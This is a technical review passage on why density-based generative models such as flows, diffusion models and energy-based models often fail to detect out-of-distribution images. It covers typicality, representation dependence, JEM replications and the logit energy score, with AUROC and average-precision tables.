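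Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause in the flow's layers. Each layer of the flows they studied hides some of the pixels, often every other one in a checkerboard pattern, and a network uses the visible pixels to compute a shift and a scale factor for each hidden pixel. The layer adds the shift to the hidden pixel and multiplies the result by the scale factor. Large scale factors raise the likelihood, but they also push the output far from zero, where the Gaussian density is low, unless the shift nearly cancels the pixel. A high likelihood therefore requires the network to predict the hidden pixels accurately.

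In a smooth image, a pixel can be predicted well from its neighbours, whatever the image shows. A flow trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. When Kirichenko and colleagues hid half the image at a time, which also hid most of the neighbouring pixels, one layer of the flow encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top.

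Narrowing the networks inside the flow's layers gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits, but a flow trained on CelebA still gave SVHN slightly higher likelihoods than the faces. Replacing pixels with 1,792 features from an image classifier had a larger effect. The AUROC rose to 0.73 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features and tested on SVHN, and came close to 1 for flows trained on SVHN or CelebA features. The layer mechanism can't be the whole explanation, though, because PixelCNN and variational autoencoders have no such layers and fail in the same way.

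Newer kinds of model also tend to assign higher densities to simpler images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the likelihoods diffusion models assign. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards the images of highest density and got cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of faces, the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), a trained energy model gave its highest densities to ImageNet pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds and its lowest to dense textures.

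*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) shows how little the subject of an image affects Glow's out-of-distribution score. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and left CIFAR-10 unchanged. Once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01, Glow's AUROC rose from very low to nearly 1, even though the SVHN images still showed house numbers.

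A real detector can't add noise only to foreign images, so the method adds noise to every input, with more for inputs that look unlike stored training images. A separate pretrained network measures the resemblance. The method worked about equally well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. In that version the flow can only measure the amount of noise, so all the information about the image comes from the pretrained network.

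The same sensitivity is useful for catching faulty images. Many sensor faults show up in fine detail, even though fine detail is a poor guide to whether a picture shows a truck or a house number. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) built a flow that models fine detail given an image's coarse content, and used it to detect noise, contrast changes and other corruptions.

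### Entropy, and how a perfect model could fail

These experiments describe fitted models, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) argue in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that a perfect model could also favour simple images. Their argument uses the entropy H(Q), which is the average of −log q(x) over inputs from Q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the same inputs. The entropy is large when Q spreads its probability over many inputs. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite when Q produces inputs that P can't.

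For a model P_θ, the average log-likelihood of inputs from Q is

−KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q).

If the model matches P exactly, inputs from P have an average log-density of −H(P), so Q gets the higher average whenever KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) is less than H(P). The narrow Gaussian, with half the spread of P, meets this condition because its divergence from P (0.64) and its entropy (1.45) add up to 2.09, while the entropy of P is 2.84, all in natural logarithms.

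The published Glow figures allow a similar rough split for images. A Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.06 bits per dimension on held-out SVHN images, so the entropy of SVHN is probably no more than that. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.39 bits on the same images, so its divergence from SVHN is probably at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model is therefore a very poor model of house numbers, but it still gives them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images because SVHN has so much less entropy.

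Likelihood ratios often do better because subtracting the log-likelihood under a reference model cancels the H(Q) term in the average.

The argument holds only if P and Q overlap. If no house number could come from P, KL(Q‖P) would be infinite and a perfect model would give SVHN an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and concede that, because nobody observes such values, poor model fit may be part of the problem.

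### The typical set

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, blamed the failure on a mismatch between the regions where a model's density is highest and its typical set, the region where its samples fall. The typical set consists roughly of inputs whose −log p(x) is close to the model's entropy.

Suppose P produces a list of 100 digits, each independently 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise. The likeliest single list is all ones. It is 3²⁵ times, or about 850 billion times, as likely as any particular list with 75 ones and 25 zeros, but there are about 2.4 × 10²³ such lists. More than 98% of draws have between 65 and 85 ones, while the all-ones list turns up about three times in ten trillion draws.

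A detector that rejects low probabilities would never reject the all-ones list, but a typicality test would. The entropy of P is 56.2 nats, and most lists drawn from P have a −log p(x) within 10 nats of that, while the all-ones list has 28.8. On this view a house number is like the all-ones list, because the image model gives it high density but almost never produces samples that look like it. Nalisnick and colleagues reported that their typicality test detected the foreign datasets in several of the cases where likelihood had failed.

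Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Its defenders prefer it because it is small and contains almost all the probability, but replacing one of its lists with 75 ones by the all-ones list gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. By the same reasoning, a detector should accept the all-ones list and reject the list it replaced. Unlike the alternatives, the typical set has members that are all almost equally likely, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason to base a detector on that property.

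The objection shows that more than one set can be small and probable, but not that rejecting the all-ones list is a mistake. If foreign inputs tend to be unusually uniform, rejecting that list is sensible and causes almost no false alarms. Whether they do depends on Q and can't be determined from P.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical-set view requires SVHN to lie within the support of CIFAR-10, which would make perfect detection impossible. This objection seems weaker, because an imperfect detector can still make very few errors. A rule that rejects only the all-ones list, for example, wrongly rejects an input from P about three times in ten trillion.

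Some evidence suggests that real images are not close to equally likely. According to *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026), Guth and colleagues found with recent density models that the log probabilities of real images vary widely and depend on content. A typicality test for such images must accept a wide range of values, and many images from other distributions could fall inside it. Kirichenko and colleagues note the same limitation.

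Grathwohl and colleagues tried a related score, the steepness of the density around a point. They reasoned that a high-density point outside the typical set should sit on a narrow peak, where the density changes quickly. For models with exactly computable likelihoods, such as Glow, neither this score nor the likelihood itself was reliable.

### A small error in the wrong place

Zhang and colleagues think that the fitted models simply assign the wrong density to house numbers. They give a small example in which an error that large harms neither the images a model generates nor its likelihood on held-out data.

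Let P be uniform over 1,000,000 points, and let Q be uniform over 10,000 other points. The supports don't overlap, so the true probabilities separate P from Q perfectly. Now suppose a fitted model matches P except that it takes 1% of the probability from each of P's points and spreads it evenly over Q's. The model then gives each of Q's points probability 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ it gives each of P's points.

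The model now assigns every point from Q a higher probability than every point from P, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The average log-likelihood of held-out data from P falls only from −13.816 to −13.826, and 99% of the model's samples are still valid. If Q has only 100 points, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to reverse the ranking, which makes one sample in 10,000 invalid.

The example works because Q's support is much smaller than P's. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is plausible for the image datasets, since there are many more ways to arrange pixels into a texture than into a smooth surface. The Glow figures fit this explanation. A divergence of 1,020 bits means the CIFAR-10 model gives all SVHN-like images together a probability of roughly 2^(−1,020), so in practice it would never generate one, even though it gives each of them a higher density than it gives a typical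 CIFAR-10 image.

For the same reason, held-out CIFAR-10 images can't show whether a model will detect SVHN. Suppose someone altered the model to give every SVHN-like image a density of zero and spread the freed probability over the other images. The average log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images would rise by about 2^(−1,020), which is too small for any test set to reveal. Yet the altered model would detect SVHN perfectly, while the original fails.

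In a related result, Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density with the same values on all the training images and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of other images. Both densities give the training set the same likelihood, so the outcome of maximum-likelihood training depends on the architecture and the optimisation method, which in current models favour smooth images. The same architectures have the capacity to separate the difficult pairs, since they do so when training also lowers the density of chosen outliers.

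Estimation error would also explain why typicality tests sometimes succeed. If a model wrongly gives house numbers very high likelihoods, those values will be far from the training average, and a test that measures this distance will flag them. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard such a test as a correction for a known error, so its success is not evidence that the true density of house numbers is high.

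### The same inputs on a different scale

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different objection to the density score, which is that density depends on how the inputs are represented. Changing the scale without losing information can change which inputs have higher density, even if the model is perfect on both scales.

Suppose inputs x lie between 0 and 1 and have density 2x, so larger values are more common. If we record u = x² instead, the new density is the old one divided by the rate at which u changes with x, which is 2x. The result is 2x/2x = 1, so every input gets the same density score. If we record v = x⁴ instead, the rate is 4x³ and the density is 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which is highest for the smallest inputs.

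The table shows what this does to two inputs, and to the AUROC when all foreign inputs lie very close to x = 0.3.

| Recorded value | Density at x = 0.3 | Density at x = 0.9 | AUROC for foreign inputs near 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.91 |
| u = x² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| v = x⁴ | 5.56 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any positive density on a convex region and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a reversible change of representation can make the density equal that score. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they also rely on the density.

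"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" argues that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer under any continuous, reversible change of representation, but density scores can change. Images are usually represented as a grid of pixel values, which depend on the camera's settings and on later processing. Nobody chose that scale to give unusual images low density. A likelihood ratio stays the same because the change of representation divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the ratio requires a second distribution, and choosing one means guessing where out-of-distribution inputs come from.

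Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of scale can move a point into the support. In the example, an input at x = 1.2 has density zero both before and after squaring. If all foreign inputs lie outside the support, the true density ranks them below every input from P on every scale.

Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to either dataset makes the supports overlap, because Gaussian noise can in principle turn any image into any other. This is correct, but if the noise is slight and house numbers are far from every image that P produces, their true density on the pixel scale will be positive but tiny, and the ranking will still be right. The noise argument removes the guarantee that holds on every scale, but it gives no reason to expect house numbers to rank highest when the inputs are pixels.

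### Better detection from a worse model

Zhang and colleagues also used images to test their claim that a misfitted model can detect out-of-distribution inputs better than the true density. They needed an image distribution with a known density, so they used a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as P and treated its samples as the in-distribution data. They then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of these samples and deliberately stopped after 50 passes through the data.

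The smaller model fit the data worse than the true density did, at 3.67 bits per dimension on held-out samples compared with 3.45. But with CelebA as the out-distribution, its AUROC was 0.98, higher than the true density's 0.96. The poor fit had lowered the likelihood of the faces more than that of the in-distribution samples.

These figures aren't comparable with the 0.57 that Grathwohl and colleagues report for Glow on CelebA, because the in-distribution inputs here are generated images, not CIFAR-10 photographs. The difference of 0.02 is also small and concerns only one out-distribution. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar case with real data, in which Schirrmeister and colleagues found that replacing Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones improved its detection of the difficult datasets but worsened its likelihoods.

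Zhang and colleagues count this as a reason to doubt that the supports of real image datasets overlap, because it would be odd for a wrong model to outperform the right one. But the narrow Gaussian has this property without contradiction. Their better argument is that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number.

The assumption that P and Q do not overlap cannot be tested with a finite dataset. Finding no house numbers in 60,000 images is equally consistent with a probability of zero and a probability of 2^(−1,020) under P. The assumption also depends on Q as much as on P. It is convincing when Q is SVHN, but much less so when Q is CIFAR-100, which includes pickup trucks.

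## Energy models trained as densities: the first results and a controlled test

A flow can compute its density only because all of its layers are reversible. Energy models don't need reversible layers, since any network that turns an image into a single number defines an energy. In 2019, two groups reported that energy models trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers lower densities than CIFAR-10 images more often than not, whereas Glow almost always gave them higher densities. This suggested that the failure came from flows and similar models, not from density scores in general. Later experiments, with more datasets and repeated training runs, were less favourable to energy models.

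### Fitting an energy without knowing Z

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network's parameters θ to raise the average of log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z over the training data. Lowering the energy of the training images raises the first term, but it can also increase Z, which depends on the energy of every possible image. Training doesn't need Z itself, only the derivative of log Z with respect to θ. Because Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)), this derivative is minus the mean of ∂E(x′)/∂θ over inputs x′ drawn from the model itself. Hence

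∂ log p(x)/∂θ = mean of ∂E(x′)/∂θ over x′ from the model − ∂E(x)/∂θ.

A training step in this direction lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images that the model currently produces.

Suppose there are only a few possible inputs and each has its own adjustable energy. The average training step changes the energy of an input a in proportion to p_θ(a) − p(a), the model's probability minus the true one. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to an input whose true probability is 0.3, the energy of that input goes up. Training stops when the two probabilities agree for every input.

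For an input that never occurs in the data, the upward push on its energy is proportional to the probability the model assigns it. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned all SVHN-like images together a probability of roughly 2^(−1,020), and a push of that size has no effect. The energy of SVHN images still changes during training because all inputs share the network's parameters, but these changes are mostly side effects of updates driven by other images. The ranking of SVHN images therefore depends largely on the architecture, as it does for flows.

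The difficult part is drawing images from the model. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, and Grathwohl and colleagues both used Langevin dynamics, which starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly applies

x_{i+1} = x_i − (α/2) · ∂E(x_i)/∂x_i + Gaussian noise of variance α.

Each step moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the energy fastest and then adds random noise. With small steps and a very long run, the resulting images follow the model's density.

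Practical runs are much shorter. Grathwohl and colleagues took 20 steps per training update. To save time, they started all but 5% of runs from one of 10,000 stored results of earlier runs, and the rest from fresh noise. They also chose the noise separately from the step size, using a standard deviation of 0.01 where the theory calls for about 1.4. With so little noise, a sampler taking small steps would follow exp(−20,000·E(x)) instead of exp(−E(x)). This change of scale does not affect how the energy ranks inputs. The short runs are a more serious problem, because the samples may not represent the model's density on any scale.

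Du and Mordatch tested their model, which later papers call IGEBM, on SVHN, Textures, single-colour images, uniform noise and blends of two CIFAR-10 images. Its mean AUROC was 0.62, against 0.47 for PixelCNN++, the best of the other density models. But its AUROC varied widely between datasets. *Equilibrium Matching* (2025) lists IGEBM at 0.63 on SVHN but below chance on Textures (0.48) and single-colour images (0.39).

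### Reading a classifier's logits as a joint energy

Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that one can read an energy function off any ordinary classifier. Besides computing class probabilities p(y|x) from the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), they used them to define a joint density over images and labels,

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

Summing over the labels gives

p(x) = Σ exp(f_y(x)) / Z,

so the energy of an image is E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_y(x)). Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and returns the usual softmax.

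Training on labels alone doesn't determine this energy. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give −E(x) = 3.17. Adding 10 to each logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but raises −E(x) to 13.17, which multiplies the density by about 22,000. A classifier could shift all the logits by a different amount for each image without changing any of its predictions.

The joint energy-based model, or JEM, settles this by training on both terms of

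log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x).

The first term uses Langevin samples and the second is the ordinary classification loss. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a similar plain classifier, and could also generate images. Training was unstable, and Grathwohl and colleagues often had to restart it with a lower learning rate or more regularisation.

They then compared several scores, all from models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives their AUROCs.

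| Score | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Blends of CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Glow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Density | IGEBM | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Density | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Softmax confidence | Plain classifier | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Softmax confidence | JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gradient norm | Glow | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
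| Gradient norm | IGEBM | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gradient norm | JEM | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

JEM's density does better than IGEBM's on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, but not on the blends. The gap is widest on CIFAR-100, where IGEBM is at chance. Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that the labels may explain the improvement.

A plain classifier's softmax confidence beats JEM's density by a wide margin on SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-100, but loses to it on CelebA (faces). Which score is better overall depends on the mix of out-of-distribution inputs. The density trails by 0.26 on SVHN and leads by 0.13 on CelebA, so on a mix of only those two, it would do better only if more than two thirds of the inputs came from CelebA.

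In all four columns, JEM's softmax confidence beats the density that joint training was meant to provide. Joint training did make the classifier better at detecting faces.

### The gradient-norm score

The gradient-norm score is the negative norm of ∂log p(x)/∂x, so inputs score low where the density is steep. Computing it doesn't require Z. With JEM, it does better than the density on all four datasets. With Glow, it has the highest AUROC in the SVHN column, 0.95, but only 0.29 on faces and 0.27 on blends, failures that a test on SVHN alone would have missed.

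The argument that high-density inputs outside the typical set sit on narrow peaks fails for the standard Gaussian. The gradient of its log density at x is −x, whose norm is zero at the centre and grows with distance, so the gradient-norm score ranks points exactly as the density does. Both scores get an AUROC of 0.2 against the Gaussian with half the spread. The typical-set argument therefore doesn't imply that the good results with JEM will carry over to other trained networks or datasets.

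### Training JEM again

Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that JEM consistently gives higher likelihoods to in-distribution data. In a replication study comparing two samplers for JEM, Knopov (2026) points out that this claim rests on single-run estimates. Knopov trained the model twice, changing only the random seed, and measured the density score's AUROC on SVHN at seven points in each run.

Classification accuracy matched the original almost exactly, at 92.9% and 92.5%, but the AUROC on SVHN was lower. Its best values in the two runs were 0.57 and 0.61, compared with the original 0.67, and it was below 0.5 at seven of the fourteen points. In the first run it fell from 0.56 at epoch 65 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) to 0.42 at epoch 85, then rose to 0.57 at epoch 105, while accuracy stayed at about 92% or slightly higher. The two runs collapsed at epochs 116 and 122.

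Accuracy therefore doesn't show when the energy has started to rank house numbers above CIFAR-10 images. A researcher could use the AUROC on SVHN to decide when to stop training, but that requires knowing in advance that house numbers are the inputs to reject.

Knopov also tried running the sampler for 20 steps from each test image before scoring it. At the best point of the first run, this lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.57 to 0.50. That isn't surprising, since the sampler also moves out-of-distribution images towards low energy.

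### A controlled comparison

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the networks, training methods and datasets all differ. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) trained energy models in three ways and tested them on the same inputs.

The first method, contrastive divergence, is the Langevin procedure described above. Training diverged with 20 steps, so they used 100. The second, sliced score matching, fits the slope of the model's log density to that of the data's along random directions. It needs neither Z nor samples from the model. The third, VERA, trains a second network to generate the samples and rewards it for varied samples.

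The two baselines were a flow (Glow for images) and the logit energy score of an ordinary classifier. The in-distributions were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless. For the tabular data, Elflein and colleagues held out some classes as the out-distribution. They called these classes and the foreign image datasets "natural" out-distributions. The "non-natural" ones were noise, inputs with a single constant value, and images with unscaled pixel values.

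They measured average precision instead of AUROC. To compute it, one ranks the inputs from highest to lowest score and, at each in-distribution input, takes the share of inputs up to and including that one that are in-distribution. Average precision is the mean of these shares. For in-distribution scores of 5, 4 and 2 and foreign scores of 3 and 1, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is about 92%. With two equally large groups, random scores give about 50%, and the lowest possible value is about 30.7%, when every foreign input outscores every in-distribution input.

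Averaged over the datasets, contrastive divergence did 11.9% better than the flow and VERA did 4.3% better, while score matching did 4.3% worse. The gains over the classifier's logit energy were much larger, at 62.9% for contrastive divergence, 55.0% for VERA and 36.4% for score matching. Elflein and colleagues concluded that energy models have no consistent advantage over flows.

The detailed results are even less favourable than the averages. The gains are relative, so an increase from 31.6% to 60.7% on SVHN counts as a gain of 92%. Contrastive divergence beat the flow on only two of the ten natural out-distributions, SVHN and Textures. The equally weighted mean of its relative gains over all twenty out-distributions is about 2%, so the published 11.9% presumably uses a different weighting.

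The next table shows average precision in per cent for models trained on CIFAR-10, with the spread across runs. (The study credits its Textures images to work on surface defects, so they may not be the collection by Cimpoi and colleagues.)

| Model | SVHN | Textures | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | 60.7 ± 24.6 | 76.2 ± 17.4 | 50.5 ± 2.1 | 43.9 ± 5.9 |
| Score matching | 45.8 ± 7.2 | 48.8 ± 4.3 | 53.8 ± 3.1 | 57.7 ± 7.0 |
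| VERA | 37.3 ± 4.7 | 46.3 ± 8.1 | 56.0 ± 2.7 | 74.0 ± 2.6 |
| Flow (Glow) | 31.6 | 50.2 | 58.3 | 74.7 |
| Classifier's logit energy | 47.5 ± 4.6 | 39.2 ± 2.3 | 62.8 ± 1.5 | 64.5 ± 2.4 |

Contrastive divergence has the highest average precision on SVHN and Textures and the lowest on CIFAR-100 and CelebA. Its results on SVHN vary so much between runs that one run could detect house numbers well and the next could do worse than chance. This agrees with what Knopov later found for JEM.

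Elflein and colleagues selected models in a way that favoured the energy models. They chose the version of each energy model with the highest average precision on foreign validation images, which for CIFAR-10 came from CelebA and CIFAR-100. They chose the flow by its likelihood and the classifier by its accuracy, neither of which involves foreign data. Only the energy models were therefore selected using images from two of the test distributions, yet the one trained by contrastive divergence still came last on both.

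The models treated the same content very differently depending on whether its pixel values were scaled. For CIFAR-10, the unscaled images were SVHN house numbers with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of the small range used in training. Glow detected these with an average precision of 100%, but scored only 31.6% on properly scaled house numbers, close to the worst possible result.

### Labels, features and bottlenecks

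Elflein and colleagues suspected that their energy models, like flows, respond mainly to low-level properties such as smoothness. To test this, they smoothed images of random noise to different degrees. Energy models trained without labels gave smoother noise higher densities, while smoothing had little effect on the densities from a model trained with labels. They then altered clothing images step by step to raise the density each model assigned them. The garments became almost indistinguishable with the model trained without labels, but mostly kept the look of their class with the one trained with labels.

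The study tested three ways of making the energy respond to the content of an image. The first was to add a classification loss, as in JEM. On average, this improved detection of natural out-distributions by 29.61% and worsened detection of non-natural ones by 11.74%. The gain came mainly from Fashion-MNIST and the tabular data. On CIFAR-10, detection of natural out-distributions worsened by 11% for contrastive divergence and 1% for VERA, but improved by 7% for score matching.

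A classification loss trains the network to detect features that separate the classes, such as shirts from shoes, but not to detect that an input is noise. Adding labels raised the average precision of a VERA model trained on CIFAR-10 from 74% to 85% on faces, but lowered it from 100% to 45% on noise. Adding labels therefore amounts to assuming that out-of-distribution inputs will differ from the training data in the same ways that the classes differ from one another.

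*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021), a master's thesis on the same experiments, looks more closely at the harm to detection on non-natural inputs. When the classification loss had a large weight, the density grew exponentially with distance from the training data. Z may then be infinite, in which case the function does not define a probability distribution. The classification loss depends only on p(y|x), so it does not keep the density low far from the training data.

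Elflein repaired this by forcing the weights in the last layer to be negative. The values that reach this layer are never negative, so as they grow, every logit falls and the energy rises. With score matching and labels, the changed network improved on its baseline for CIFAR-10 by 41% on natural inputs and 48% on non-natural ones. Without the change, labels had improved results by 7% on natural inputs and worsened them by 28% on non-natural ones. The repair is based on the assumption that inputs far from the training data should be rejected. That suits unscaled images and noise, but not obviously CIFAR-100, whose images lie in the same range as CIFAR-10's. Elflein acknowledges that behaviour far from the data cannot explain the gain on natural images, and suggests that the constraint may also regularise training.

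The second approach was to train the energy model on a classifier's internal features instead of on pixels. This gave the largest gain on natural out-distributions, 53.65% on average, and a gain of 10.98% on non-natural ones. With contrastive divergence and CIFAR-10, average precision rose to 97.4% on SVHN, 98.6% on Textures and 77.9% on CIFAR-100, and the large spread between runs disappeared.

But the same model had an average precision of 30.7% on the unscaled house numbers, the worst possible result. It detected the scaled house numbers almost perfectly but ranked the unscaled ones above every CIFAR-10 image, the reverse of Glow's behaviour. An energy computed from features also cannot separate two images that have the same features, however different their pixels are. Using a classifier's features therefore assumes that the differences the classifier discards don't matter for detection.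 This assumption is reasonable when the foreign inputs are photographs of other things, but poor when they come from a faulty camera or a preprocessing mistake.

The third approach inserted bottlenecks, narrow layers that reduce the size of the network's internal representation to a fifth after each block. For CIFAR-10, this improved results by 15% to 20% on natural inputs and by 20% to 33% on non-natural inputs, depending on the training method. For Fashion-MNIST, the gains on natural inputs ranged from 2% to 68%, and one method did 6% worse on non-natural inputs. Bottlenecks need no labels, but using them also involves a judgement about which differences matter. They force the network to discard information, and the approach assumes that redundant fine detail will be discarded first and that out-of-distribution inputs differ in what remains.

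These changes alter which inputs share a level set, and they help when the chosen out-distributions differ from P in ways the network still detects. None of them makes exp(−E(x)) a better estimate of the density of the pixels.

### Later energy models on the same datasets

Since 2020, much of the work on energy models has focused on replacing or improving the Langevin sampler. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) reports better detection than earlier methods on every test except blends of CIFAR-10 images. It attributes the gain to samples that explore more of the energy function during training, which leaves fewer regions with accidentally low energy. *Learning Energy-based Model via Dual-MCMC Teaching* (2023) trains the energy model alongside two helper networks and reports an AUROC of 0.94 on SVHN.

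*Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* (2025) uses a generator network in place of Langevin sampling. Earlier methods of this kind both minimised and maximised the same lower bound on the training loss, which may make training unstable. The 2025 method adds an upper bound, and it has several versions because both bounds can be computed in different ways.

*Equilibrium Matching* trains a network to output vectors that point from noise towards real images and shrink to zero at the images themselves. One variant derives these vectors from an explicit energy, which can serve as an out-of-distribution score.

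The table lists AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. A dash marks a dataset for which the cited papers give no figure.

| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Textures | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved contrastive divergence (2020) | 0.91 | 0.83 | – | – |
| VERA, as listed in 2023 | 0.83 | 0.73 | – | 0.33 |
| VERA, as measured in 2025 | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Dual-MCMC teaching (2023) | 0.94 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
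| Two bounds: singular values and gradient penalty (2025) | 0.88 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Two bounds: mutual information and diffusion (2025) | 0.53 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Lower bound with a simple gradient penalty (2025) | 0.66 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Equilibrium Matching, energy variant (2025) | 0.55 | – | 0.49 | – |
| JEM, two new runs (2026) | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.62 | 0.73, 0.73 | – |

The newest models are not the best, and the ranking changes from column to column. Dual-MCMC teaching has the highest AUROC on SVHN but is well behind improved contrastive divergence on CIFAR-100. In the 2023 list, VERA detects SVHN well but scores far below chance on CelebA faces. Elflein and colleagues had found the opposite, with average precision below chance on SVHN and well above it on CelebA. Their network was small, and they chose their models partly by how well the models detected faces.

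*Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* compares three versions, and the best one changes with the out-distribution. The version with singular values does best on SVHN, and the one with a simple penalty does best on CIFAR-100. The version with diffusion is close to chance on both, but it scores 0.84, well ahead of the others, when the models train on drawings of anime faces and must reject photographs of bedrooms. The paper finds "no clear winner" and advises caution in interpreting the results.

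The model with the best average score can change with the choice of out-distributions. *Equilibrium Matching* reports the highest average for its own model, 0.68 against 0.50 for IGEBM, across SVHN, Textures and single-colour images. Its model scores a perfect 1.00 on the single-colour images. Without them, IGEBM would have the higher average, 0.56 against 0.52.

Training has become more stable in some of this work. Yin et al., in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, extend the joint approach to ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have tested joint energy models almost exclusively on images. Elflein and colleagues did test one on non-image data, the Sensorless dataset. Their energy model, trained with labels and contrastive divergence, had an average precision of 94.5%, practically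 the same as the 94.4% of a flow trained without labels.

It is also unclear how much the good results on SVHN depend on density. *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* compares six models, including the critic of a generative adversarial network, which is the part trained to tell real images from generated ones. The critic's output is not an estimate of the data's density, and on simple two-dimensional data it did not usefully reflect the density. On SVHN, however, the critic had an AUROC of 0.80, the second best of the six.

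## The energy score of an ordinary classifier on six test datasets

Liu and colleagues fitted no density at all. In 2020 they took a network that had learned only to classify images, left its weights alone, and computed from its logits the same energy that Grathwohl and colleagues had used in JEM. The logit energy score is

−E(x) = log Σ exp(f_i(x)),

where f₁(x), …, f_K(x) are the logits. It costs almost nothing, because the classifier computes the logits anyway.

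The score is never lower than the largest logit, f_max, and never exceeds it by more than log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Liu and colleagues relate it to softmax confidence by

log(confidence) = E(x) + f_max(x).

For logits of 3, 1 and 0, the energy is −3.17 and the largest logit is 3. Their sum, −0.17, is the logarithm of the confidence, which is 0.84.

The energy score equals f_max(x) − log(confidence), where f_max(x) is the largest logit. For a given largest logit, the score therefore rises as the classifier's confidence falls. Logits of 3, 3 and 3 give a confidence of 0.33 and a score of 4.10, while logits of 3, −5 and −5 give a confidence of almost 1 and a score of 3.00. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out that log confidence enters the energy score with a minus sign and finds that the effect varies with the network. Softmax confidence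 did best on a ResNet-50d, the energy score on a MobileNetV3, and the largest logit alone on a Swin Transformer.

Liu and colleagues prefer the energy to confidence because log confidence is the sum of E(x) and f_max(x). For in-distribution inputs, E(x) tends to be lower and f_max(x) higher, so adding them removes much of the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. In their example, a WideResNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and an SVHN house number a confidence of 0.99. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. By the formula, the largest logits must have been about 11.19 and 7.10, so practically all of the energy gap comes from the largest logit.

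The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because both scores rank the CIFAR-10 image first, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on ranks. A wider gap between two images is useful only if it reflects a better ordering of other images.

### What the training loss leaves open

The paper's abstract describes energy scores as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". In the conference version, Liu and colleagues derive this by writing p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z and taking logarithms. But this works for almost any score, so the derivation doesn't show whether the resulting density resembles the one the training images came from.

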